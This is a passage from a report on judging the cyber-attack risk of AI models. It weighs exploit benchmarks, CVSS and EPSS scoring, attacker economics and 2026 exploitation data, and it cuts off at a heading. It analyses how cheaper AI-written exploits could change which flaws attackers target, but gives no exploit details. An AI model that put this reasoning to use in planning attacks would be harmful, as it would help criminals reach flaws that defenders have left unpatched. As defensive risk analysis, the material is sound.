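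Astra's drop from 100 percent to 39.0 percent on newer bugs may overstate how much its score depended on memory, because the two figures may count attempts differently. In OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a bug earns full credit if any of five attempts reaches code execution. OpenAI describes the results on the newer bugs as code-execution rates, which might be averages over single attempts. If so, Astra's best-of-five score on the newer bugs could be anywhere from 39 to 92 percent.

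Whether a remembered exploit should count toward the score depends on what the score is for. An attacker can use one against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, so recalling it is a real ability. But if the exploit is already public, the attacker could have found it without the model, so the model adds little.

Testers can avoid contamination by using new or private tasks. Ristea and Mavroudis picked 14 bugs that a competition had only just released. OpenAI has adopted SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does, using tasks from 19 privately developed programs. But good new tasks take a lot of work to make, and small sets give imprecise scores. With 14 bugs, each one moves the score by seven points. Two of the models Ristea and Mavroudis tested triggered ten of the 14, or 71 percent. If those bugs were a random sample of similar ones, the true rate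 could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 88 percent. Repeated runs would give a more precise score for these 14 bugs, but wouldn't show how the models would do on others.

Differences between leading models are often smaller than this uncertainty. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. The margins of error were 8.0 and 8.7 points, according to monkfrom.earth, so these scores don't show which model is better.

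The cost per success is uncertain because the success rate is, and the range can be very wide when successes are rare. Irregular's 4.16 percent is consistent with one success in 24 runs. If that is the source of the figure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1 to 21 percent, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

### Cost and risk

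Even so, cost measures effort better than a pass rate does, and effort matters for risk. Many more people could probably attempt an attack that costs $224 than one that costs $100,000. Measuring cost also lets testers stop a run at an amount that a particular kind of attacker could afford, instead of at an arbitrary number of steps. And a model that does the same job for a hundredth of the price changes the risk in a way that a pass rate doesn't show.

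The cost per success on a test can differ from an attacker's cost per victim. One exploit for widely used software may work on thousands of victims, so the cost per victim could be a few cents. An attack that the model has to adapt to each network costs the full amount every time, plus whatever the attacker spends on finding victims and collecting money. Cost per success also leaves out what the victim loses, so a $965 attack counts the same whether it reaches a worthless server or a hospital's records.

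Detection is the biggest limit on cost per success as a measure, because it can make retrying impossible. Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who try many targets and lose little when a try fails. For a state-backed group attacking one well-guarded system, a failed try can alert the defenders or permanently close off the route. Suppose each try succeeds 1.7 percent of the time, and each failure carries a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. The attacker then has only about a 26 percent chance of succeeding before being caught, however much money they have. In the test, the same model would still have an expected cost per success of $224.

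## What do CVSS and EPSS show about predicting attacks from technical properties?

For about twenty years, security teams have relied on the idea that a flaw's technical properties show how big a threat it is. Exploit tests rely on a similar idea. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5 percent of their open vulnerabilities each month. Because teams can't fix everything at once, they rank flaws by a score and patch the highest-scoring ones first. Researchers have compared these rankings with records of the flaws attackers went on to use, so there is evidence on how well exploitability predicts threat.

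### How CVSS rates a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), introduced in 2005, is the standard way to score the severity of a security flaw. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, manages it. Scores range from 0 to 10, where 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

Most published scores are Base scores, which cover only properties of the flaw that don't change over time. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions. Four are about how easy the flaw is to exploit:

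- Attack vector: can the attacker reach the flaw over the internet, or only from a nearby network or the machine itself?
- Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control?
- Privileges required: does the attacker need an account first, and how powerful an account?
- User interaction: does a victim have to do something, such as open a file?

Three more questions are about the damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data changes) and availability (the system stops working). The last, called scope, is whether the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw.

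Every answer has a fixed numerical weight. Santana, Cogo and de Sá (2024), in *SECSCORE*, set out the equations. When the damage stays within the component, they are:

**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction**

**impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))**

The Base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For damage that spreads, CVSS uses a different formula, which usually gives higher scores.

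The flaw in the clinic's booking site gets the worst answer to all four exploitability questions, because anyone on the internet can send the unusual request. The weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which makes exploitability 3.9. If the staff page reveals only minor information, the weights are 0.22 for confidentiality and zero for integrity and availability, so impact is 1.4 and the Base score is 5.3. If the request let the attacker run any code on the server, all three weights would be 0.56, impact would be 5.9 and the Base score would be 9.8.

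Neither score depends on how many organizations use the booking software or whether the server holds anything worth stealing. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, point out that FIRST's CVSS specification warns that the Base score isn't meant to reflect overall risk, but many organizations use it that way. The payment card industry's security standard required companies to fix every flaw that scored above 4.0, and in 2019 the US government ordered its agencies to fix flaws rated high or critical under CVSS.

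CVSS also has optional metrics for things that change over time, including how mature the available exploits are. But experts have to update these by hand and rarely do. Santana and colleagues found that in one large database, at least 90 percent of the flaws from a given year still had no exploit rating until seven years later.

Version 4.0, which FIRST adopted in late 2023, renamed this group of metrics "Threat" and replaced the scope question with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also gave the scores new labels. CVSS-B is the Base score alone, and CVSS-BTE also includes the threat and the user's own environment. These labels make it harder to mistake severity for risk, but someone still has to supply the threat information.

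### Did attackers use the high-scoring flaws?

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested CVSS with the case-control method, which researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers started with people who had the disease, found similar people to compare them with, and looked back at how many in each group smoked. In the CVSS study, exploitation in the wild, meaning that real attackers used the flaw, takes the place of the disease, and the CVSS score takes the place of smoking.

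An earlier version of the study, Allodi and Massacci's *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), describes the method in detail. It compared 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded in attacks with three collections: about 50,000 flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), 8,122 flaws with a demonstration exploit in the public archive Exploit-DB, and 114 flaws in exploit kits sold on the black market. Allodi and Massacci drew 400 random samples from each collection, matched to the attacked flaws by type of impact, and checked how often flaws with higher and lower CVSS scores appeared in Symantec's records.

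| Collection | Share attacked, CVSS 6 or higher | Share attacked, CVSS below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Flaws with a demonstration exploit | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Flaws in black-market exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% |

Attackers were more than three times as likely to use a higher-scoring flaw than a lower-scoring one, so CVSS scores have some predictive value. But 95 percent of the higher-scoring flaws in the top row never appeared in Symantec's records. A cutoff at 6 caught 92 percent of the attacked flaws but also flagged about 76 percent of the others, so it was nearly useless for deciding which flaws to leave for later.

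The existence of a demonstration exploit was a better predictor of attack, and the 2014 article, which used different controls, found a larger effect. But about seven in eight of the higher-scoring flaws with such an exploit still showed no sign of attack. Allodi and Massacci suggest this is because security researchers write demonstration exploits to earn bounties or show off their skills, and tend to pick easy flaws. Exploit-DB also covered only 393 of the 1,277 attacked flaws, so a flaw with no exploit listed there could still be attacked.

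Inclusion in an exploit kit was by far the strongest predictor. It shows that a criminal expected other criminals to pay for the exploit, which isn't a technical property of the flaw. However, the bottom row covers only about 100 flaws, and Symantec's data mostly reflects mass attacks rather than operations against a single chosen target.

The exploitability score, which should be the most relevant part of CVSS, hardly distinguished the flaws. The study used the older version 2, and nearly every flaw in every collection scored between 8 and 10 on its ten-point exploitability scale. A measure is little use for ranking when almost everything scores near the top, which is also why OpenAI retired benchmarks that its models had saturated.

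Attackers seemed to weigh effort against reward. Flaws that were moderately hard to exploit but had a high impact made up 33 percent of the attacked flaws and only 8 percent of the NVD. Moderately hard flaws with less impact made up 6 percent of the attacked flaws and 23 percent of the NVD. Attackers used flaws that were easy to exploit whatever their impact. Allodi argues in a doctoral thesis that economic forces like these are a key factor in a vulnerability's risk, and that a technical analysis of the flaw can't capture them.

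### Disagreement over a single score

CVSS scores also depend on who assigns them. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) summarizes a survey in which 196 professional users rated the same flaws differently. Some users also changed their rating when they scored a flaw a second time. The inconsistencies came largely from unclear definitions, including the definition of scope, a metric that CVSS version 4.0 removed.

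Such disagreements can affect what gets patched. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, follow CVE-2025-68613, a flaw published in December 2025. On day 7 it had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider. By day 30 the NVD had issued its own score of 8.8. A team with time for only the highest-scoring 5 percent of flaws would have looked at it on day 7 but not on day 30. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog, its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

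Exploit tests with automatic checks are scored more consistently than CVSS. But even if CVSS assessors were consistent, they would still be rating how severe a vulnerability is rather than how likely it is to be attacked.

### How EPSS predicts attacks

For every flaw in the CVE catalog, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) directly estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates daily.

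The first version of EPSS, from 2019, was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet and estimated the chance that attackers would use a flaw within 12 months of its publication. Jacobs and colleagues built it from 25,159 flaws, of which attackers had used 921, or 3.7 percent, in that period. The share was 16.5 percent among flaws with published exploit code and 37.1 percent among flaws with a weaponized exploit, which they defined as one in an attack toolkit such as Metasploit.

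This version had 16 features: seven software vendors, six properties of the flaw, two facts about exploit code and the number of references in the CVE entry. It added up a weight for each feature and converted the total into a probability. The weights are public, so we can calculate how much exploit code affected the probability. The table does this for a flaw that allows remote code execution and has three references in its entry, comparing a vendor that has no weight of its own in the model with Microsoft.

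| Predicted chance of attack within a year | Unlisted vendor | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| No public exploit | 2% | 18% |
| Published exploit code | 8% | 49% |
| Published code and a weaponized exploit | 38% | 88% |

Exploit code makes a large difference in both columns, but so does the vendor. The Microsoft flaw with no public exploit was more than twice as likely to be attacked as the other vendor's flaw that had one. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this to how common Microsoft's products are and how long attackers have targeted them.

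Later versions replaced the spreadsheet with machine learning. Version 2 grew to 1,164 features and switched to the 30-day window, because most companies plan their patching about a month at a time. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2023, had 1,477 features. More than 1,000 of them identify the vendor. The others include the flaw's age, its CVSS ratings, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code for it is on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit.

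EPSS version 3 is a set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Published exploit code was the most influential group of features. The most influential single feature was the number of references in a flaw's CVE entry, which mostly reflects how much attention the flaw is getting.

Training such a model requires examples of flaws that did or didn't come under attack. EPSS gets these from security companies and nonprofits that run intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to attract attackers. For version 3, they supplied 6.4 million records, each showing that somebody tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. The records cover July 2016 to December 2022 and include 12,243 flaws, or 6.4 percent of all published flaws. Over 24,000 flaws had published exploit code, about twice as many as had any recorded attack.

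An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The label is binary, like the result of an exploit test, but it records whether somebody tried an exploit rather than whether the exploit worked.

Version 5 of EPSS has been live since June 15, 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, measured how well each version ranked attacked flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. On data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. Version 3 scored 0.779 on a similar measure in its own paper, but that doesn't mean EPSS has become worse, because the attack data has changed since then. Version 4, for example, added attacks detected through malware and on individual computers.

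### Coverage and efficiency

Evaluations of EPSS use two measures of a patching rule, coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a team following the rule would patch. Efficiency is the share of the flaws patched under the rule that attackers target. A team that patches every flaw has full coverage but very low efficiency.

Jacobs and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which flaws to patch, using flaws published by December 1, 2022, and attacks over the following 30 days. The first was to patch every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The second was to patch every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 8.8 percent, a cutoff they chose to match the first rule's coverage. About 4 percent of the published flaws were attacked in those 30 days. The table scales the results to 10,000 published flaws.

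| For every 10,000 published flaws | CVSS 7 or higher | EPSS 8.8% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to patch | 5,810 | 730 |
| Attacked flaws among them | about 330 | about 330 |
| Attacked flaws missed | about 70 | about 70 |
| Coverage | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | about 6% | about 45% |

A team using EPSS would get the same protection as one using CVSS with an eighth of the work. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports almost the same efficiency for each in 2025, about 6 percent for CVSS and 47 percent for EPSS, though both rules were set to cover only about three-quarters of the attacked flaws.

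Since 4 percent of all flaws were attacked, patching at random would have had an efficiency of 4 percent. Patching only flaws with high CVSS scores would have been slightly more efficient, but raising the cutoff above 7 would have barely helped. With a cutoff of 9.7, the efficiency would have been 6.5 percent.

Jacobs and colleagues also tried simpler rules. Patching every flaw that allows code execution had an efficiency of 11.4 percent and a coverage of 48 percent. Patching every flaw with an exploit in Metasploit had an efficiency of 60.5 percent but a coverage of 14.9 percent. A ready-made public exploit in Metasploit is therefore a strong sign that a flaw will be attacked, but most attacked flaws didn't have one.

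### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from the people who built EPSS, and outside researchers have been less impressed. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that recommends how urgently to act) and an index that uses machine learning to rate exploitability. The systems agreed only weakly. According to Hellsten and colleagues, just five flaws made the top 100 in all four. Four unrelated rankings would be expected to share less than one, so the systems agree somewhat, but not enough to plan around.

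Koscinski and colleagues also checked EPSS against KEV, CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. Fewer than 20 percent of those flaws reached an EPSS probability above 50 percent before CISA listed them. CVSS tended to give them high scores.

This is a real weakness, but the test is harsh. A flaw with a 20 percent chance of attack in the next month is about five times as dangerous as average and well worth patching, and the EPSS rule in the table above uses a cutoff of 8.8 percent. The comparison also favors CVSS, which gives high scores to so many flaws that it is bound to include most of the exploited ones. A flaw that attackers use before anyone has disclosed it can't have an EPSS score in time.

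Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS more fairly by selecting the same number of flaws with each. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication. CISA added 40 of these flaws to the KEV catalog over the next 180 days. The top 5 percent by EPSS score, or 1,919 flaws, included 16 of the 40, while the top 5 percent by CVSS score included five. A random selection of the same size would have included about two.

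The result for CVSS depends partly on luck, because 3,743 of the flaws tied at a score of 9.8. Every flaw with the same set of worst answers gets this score, including the clinic's flaw when it allows the attacker to run any code. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places from this group, and they chose by publication date. With the luckiest choice, CVSS would have found nine, still well short of EPSS.

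Of the flaws published in the first three months of 2026, CISA later listed 11. CVSS's list included four of them and EPSS's included three. A different choice among tied flaws could have put EPSS ahead, and 11 flaws are very weak evidence of which system is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither system's list.

Fewer than 1 percent of the flaws EPSS flagged in this study entered CISA's catalog, compared with an efficiency of about 45 percent in the earlier example. The main reason is that the two figures rest on different definitions of an attack. Sensors detect attempts against around 12,000 flaws a month, while CISA added only 40 of these 38,368 flaws to its catalog in the period studied. A claim that a score predicts exploitation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how exploitation was defined.

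Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid that hackers attacked in 2015. IronMiner is a commercial score from Lockheed Martin, where some of the researchers work. The systems again disagreed strongly. EPSS gave very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment, because criminals can't easily make money from them. But the attackers in 2015 weren't after money, and a grid defender who patched by EPSS alone could leave such equipment exposed.

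A low monthly probability can also add up over a year. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probabilities into yearly ones by assuming that they stay constant. On that assumption, a flaw with a 1 percent chance of attack in 30 days has about an 11.5 percent chance in a year.

Some of the disagreement is expected because the systems have different purposes. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, and SSVC helps decide what to do. A flaw can rank high on one and low on another without either being wrong, so it is a mistake to use one in place of another.

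### What EPSS misses

EPSS learns only from attacks that somebody detects. Most of the detectors that supply data for version 3 rely on signatures, so they recognize an attack only if someone has already described what it looks like. They also sit mostly at the edge of company networks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on industrial systems, medical devices and cars. The data may therefore include thousands of detections from a crude scan of the whole internet but none from a quiet operation against one hospital.

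This bias may exaggerate the importance of public exploits. Attack signatures are easier to write when the exploit code is public, so detectors are probably better at catching attacks that use public code. Some recorded attempts may also come from researchers trying out a published exploit. Jacobs and colleagues can't tell these apart from real attacks, though they doubt there are many. If both effects are large, public exploit code predicts detected attempts better than it predicts harmful attacks.

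The yes/no label also doesn't show how much attackers use each flaw. A flaw that attackers tried once during the month has the same label as one they tried a million times. Allodi (2015) found that exploitation has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few flaws receive a vastly disproportionate share of the attacks.

In the risk equation, EPSS is closest to the number of attempts. It doesn't measure whether they succeed or what the victim loses. Its advantage over CVSS is that its output is a probability. In version 3's tests, flaws with a given predicted probability were attacked about that often, so a company can combine the figure with its own estimate of losses, which it can't meaningfully do with a CVSS score.

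EPSS also can't score a zero-day that has no CVE entry. Attackers could manipulate scores by planting fake signals, such as posts and code, or could choose flaws with low scores, although Jacobs and colleagues had seen no evidence of either. A member of the EPSS working group, writing for the security coordination center CERT/CC, calls the development process opaque and warns that EPSS depends on donated data and labor, which could stop.

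The limit of EPSS most relevant to AI is that it is trained on past attacker behavior, from a time when writing a working exploit took scarce expertise. Attackers mostly ignored flaws that were moderately hard to exploit and offered a modest payoff. If a model can write an exploit for a few hundred dollars, some of those flaws may become worth exploiting. EPSS would keep giving them low probabilities until attackers had exploited enough of them to change the training data.

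AI could also weaken the signal EPSS relies on most, which is published exploit code. That code has been informative partly because people wrote it for only some flaws. If anyone can generate a demonstration exploit for almost any flaw, the existence of one will be weaker evidence that attackers want to use that flaw.

It isn't clear how serious this lag will be. EPSS updates its scores daily, so it can react to new exploit code or a burst of attacks within days. The EPSS probability for the flaw that the NVD downgraded to 8.8 rose from 3.5 percent on day 7 to 63.8 percent on day 30, well before CISA listed the flaw. Empirical Security also found that EPSS version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years, but those years ended in March 2025, before models were good at writing exploits. According to Empirical Security, which has an interest in saying so, Anthropic has recommended EPSS to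 teams preparing for a surge of AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

### From flaws to models

The failure of CVSS to predict which flaws attackers will use doesn't show that exploit success fails to predict which models are dangerous, because CVSS and EPSS rank flaws, while exploit tests rank models. At any one time, the same population of attackers can choose whichever flaws suit them. A new model, by contrast, can change what that whole population is able to do.

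Most flaws that were easy to exploit, and most that had public exploits, never appeared in attack data, so a successful exploit shouldn't be counted as a likely attack. A benchmark gives a model the same credit for exploiting a flaw in obscure software as for exploiting one in a product that millions of people use. Yet in the 2019 version of EPSS, the vendor alone could affect the predicted chance of attack more than the existence of an exploit. Two models with equal scores could therefore pose different risks if one does better on software that attackers care about.

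Some evidence also supports exploit tests. Published exploit code was the most influential group of features in EPSS version 3, and in the 2019 data, flaws with weaponized exploits were attacked ten times as often as the average flaw. If exploits make attacks more likely, a model that produces them is a reason for concern.

But these figures are correlations, so they don't measure the effect of adding an exploit. In the 2019 model, the unlisted vendor's flaw has an 8 percent chance of being attacked if exploit code has been published and a 2 percent chance if it hasn't. An AI model able to write exploits for every such flaw would not necessarily quadruple the number attacked, because people tend to write exploits for flaws that already interest them, and some of those flaws would have been attacked anyway. Attackers also have limited time and a limited number of uses for a break-in, so an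 exploit for a flaw that nobody wants to use may change nothing.

Attackers have used only a small share of flaws so far, but capable models could increase that share. It is small partly because exploits used to take so much expert work, which a capable model can reduce. An attacker who once had to choose a few flaws to spend weeks on could try many more, including ones in software used by only a few valuable victims.

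## How often does a working exploit become a real attack?

A flaw usually passes through several steps before it hurts anyone: the vendor discloses it, somebody publishes a demonstration exploit, somebody makes an exploit reliable enough for real attacks, and attackers decide to use it. Exploit tests measure whether a model can write the exploit. How much that ability adds to the risk depends on how many flaws get no further than each step, and on what stops them.

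### From disclosure to a usable exploit

About 4.1% of flaws that get a CVE number have public exploit code within a year, according to an estimate in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020), which studied 75,807 flaws over six years. When exploit code did appear, the median delay was two days, but some code came much later and raised the mean to 91 days. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get exploit code, while a higher CVSS score raised the chance only slightly.

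Householder and colleagues used two common repositories. Jacobs and colleagues also used GitHub for EPSS, and found exploit code for about one flaw in eight.

A demonstration exploit often needs more work before an attacker can use it. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) notes that an attacker may have to adapt an exploit to the target's setup, or engineer a new attack if nothing they have fits. A ready-made exploit in Metasploit is one sign that somebody has done this work. The EPSS results imply that about 1% of published flaws had one in late 2022.

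Each group of flaws so far seems to be a subset of the one before it, but the attacked flaws don't fit that pattern. The sensors behind EPSS detected attempts against about 640 of every 10,000 flaws, and most of those had no exploit in Metasploit. Attackers can write their own exploits or buy them privately.

Researchers rarely get to study private exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from one group of developers, covering 2002 to 2016. After finding an exploitable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to finish the exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days. The flaws then stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile.

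These figures date from before AI could write exploits. GPT-6 Astra needed a total of 41 hours for its browser exploit. But faster work may not make zero-days much cheaper, because Ablon and Bogart found that labor made up less than half of an exploit's cost. Most of the cost came from the exploit's value to buyers and its scarcity. Even so, they thought any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A model that many people can use might reduce the scarcity as well as the labor.

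AI has already increased the number of supposed demonstration exploits. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 items of public exploit code and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. But the share of GitHub submissions VulnCheck accepted fell from about 51 to 45 percent. The most common reason for rejection was that a submission contained no exploit, and many of those were AI-written summaries. The next most common was AI-written code that looked like an exploit but didn't work.

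### The work-averse attacker

Attackers may ignore most available exploits because they already have ones that work. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary computers and treat each new exploit as an investment. A new exploit has a large upfront cost, but an old one costs almost nothing to keep running. The old one earns less as victims install patches, but the attacker has no reason to replace it until a new one would earn enough extra to cover its cost.

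In the model, the attacker puts off a new exploit as long as

**C ÷ (r × N) > Δθ × δ ÷ (λ + δ)**

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per system, and N is the number of systems the attacker could target. Δθ is the share of those systems that the new exploit would reach but the old ones can't. The rest of the right side depends on how quickly victims patch (λ) and how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later (δ).

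A hypothetical example shows how cheaper exploits would affect this decision. Suppose there are 100,000 systems worth $1 each, and λ = δ, so δ ÷ (λ + δ) is one half. A new exploit costs $20,000 and would reach another 10 percent of the systems. The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.05, so the attacker waits. If an AI model cuts the cost to $2,000, the left side drops to 0.02 and the exploit is worth building. But if the new exploit only works on systems the attacker can already break into, the right side is zero and the attacker wouldn't build it, however little it costs.

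This implies that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program. Allodi and colleagues tested this prediction on Symantec's attack records, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years and ended by 2013. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers and found that, in every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. About 20 percent of the pairs used the same exploit even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart. Allodi and Massacci's earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), estimated that an exploit lasts two years before a new one replaces it.

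In one clear exception, attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7 that had become public 98 days apart. The second exploit was mostly a copy of the first with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is the closest thing in the data to a test of what attackers do when new exploits are so easy to make.

The evidence for the model is limited. Its regression explains only about 10 percent of the variation in how many machines an attack hits, and it doesn't cover skilled groups that choose a few valuable targets. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern could instead have arisen because very few people had the skill to write exploits, or because attackers struggled to find suppliers. They doubt the first explanation because competing sellers offered exploits on underground markets.

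Which explanation is right matters a great deal for AI, because a model that writes exploits would help attackers who lacked the skill to write them but would be of little use to attackers who were satisfied with their old ones.

Attackers still succeed with old exploits. Verizon found that when scans detected flaws from CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, organizations completely fixed only about a quarter of them (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Rosendahl (2026) reports in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, an analysis for Cisco's security research group, Talos, that a third of the flaws in the catalog's 2026 figures date from 2025 or earlier.

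### Exploited flaws in 2026

If AI has changed how attackers choose flaws, the change should eventually show up in the catalogs. The number of published flaws has already risen. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), also for Talos, attributes much of the surge to AI models working through decades of old code. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that they had exploited one of the October flaws.

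Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) sees a bigger effect on attacks, concluding that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The group counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a much larger total but slower growth.

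| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 | 10% over the previous half-year | 45% |
| Google, reported by Markovic | January–August | 141 | 67% per month over 2025 | Monthly total doubled from January to August |
| CISA, analyzed by Rosendahl | January–September | – | 37% over a year earlier | 105% |

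In every row, attackers exploited more flaws than before. In the VulnCheck and CISA rows, the number of published flaws clearly grew faster.

In Google's figures, exploitation of n-days grew faster than exploitation of zero-days. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate of n-days rose about two and a half times. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to analyze patches and demonstration code.

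Attackers can start using a flaw within days of its disclosure. A security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days.

### A falling share with a rising count

Reports on these figures often emphasize the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which is small and falling in VulnCheck's data. However, the number of exploited flaws can rise even while the share falls. The figures for the previous half-year are roughly reconstructed from VulnCheck's growth rates, and the last column shows what would happen if the number of published flaws doubled again and the share exploited stayed the same.

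| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | If publications doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | about 24,000 | about 35,000 | about 70,000 |
| Share exploited | about 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws | 450 | 495 | 990 |

Defenders' workload depends on the number of exploited flaws, shown in the bottom row. A company that runs all the affected software would have twice as many to deal with, even though the share hadn't changed. In the CISA figures, the number of exploited flaws rose 37 percent, but their share fell by a third because publications rose 105 percent.

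The share can also fall for administrative reasons. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth in published flaws comes from increased record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not divide one by the other.

VulnCheck also followed 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. VulnCheck compares this with the 1.4 percent for all flaws and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others. However, the 1.4 percent is the number of exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of newly published flaws, not the exploited share of a fixed group like the 1.3 percent. About 30 percent of those exploited flaws were more than a year old, and without them the figure for all flaws would be about 1 percent.

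With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.2 percent, so these flaws may be somewhat more attractive to attackers than average. Google's data support this possibility, since half of the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of the others.

The 1.3 percent shows how often attackers exploit these flaws, most of which researchers found so that vendors could fix them. It has little to do with exploit tests, because it would be the same whether attackers wrote their exploits by hand or with a model. It also covers only flaws with CVE numbers. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited.

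### Who sees an attack, and what counts

VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, and Google counted 141 in eight months. Zero Day Clock, which pools several catalogs, lists 674 for the same eight months. The counts differ so much because the catalogs use different sources and rules.

Google's percentage covers only flaws disclosed this year, while VulnCheck also counts older flaws when evidence of their exploitation first appears. The first reports of attacks on the 495 flaws came from 79 sources, and CISA was first for 19 of the flaws. Two of the most frequent first reporters, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialize in the publishing system WordPress, and a third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws are in website software of this type. An organization that watches other products would get a different total even if attackers did exactly the same things.

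VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real installations of flawed software that it puts online and monitors. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog.

An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free system for managing patient records. VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers to a batch of OpenEMR flaws on November 8, 2026, and placed decoys in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). By November 27, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using eight of the flaws. On December 4, none of the eight was in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

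A researcher using CISA's catalog would record no exploited OpenEMR flaws, while one using VulnCheck's would record eight. These counts, like the yes/no label in EPSS, don't show how heavily attackers used each flaw. One flaw accounted for 594 of the attacks and another for a single attack. The attacks show that attackers wanted to break into OpenEMR and could do so, but they hit decoys, so they don't show how many clinics lost data.

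This limits how well anyone can check exploit scores against real attacks. If a model helped criminals attack the same few flaws ten times as often, these catalogs could all stay the same length even though the number of attempts in the risk equation had risen tenfold.

### Three days or 80

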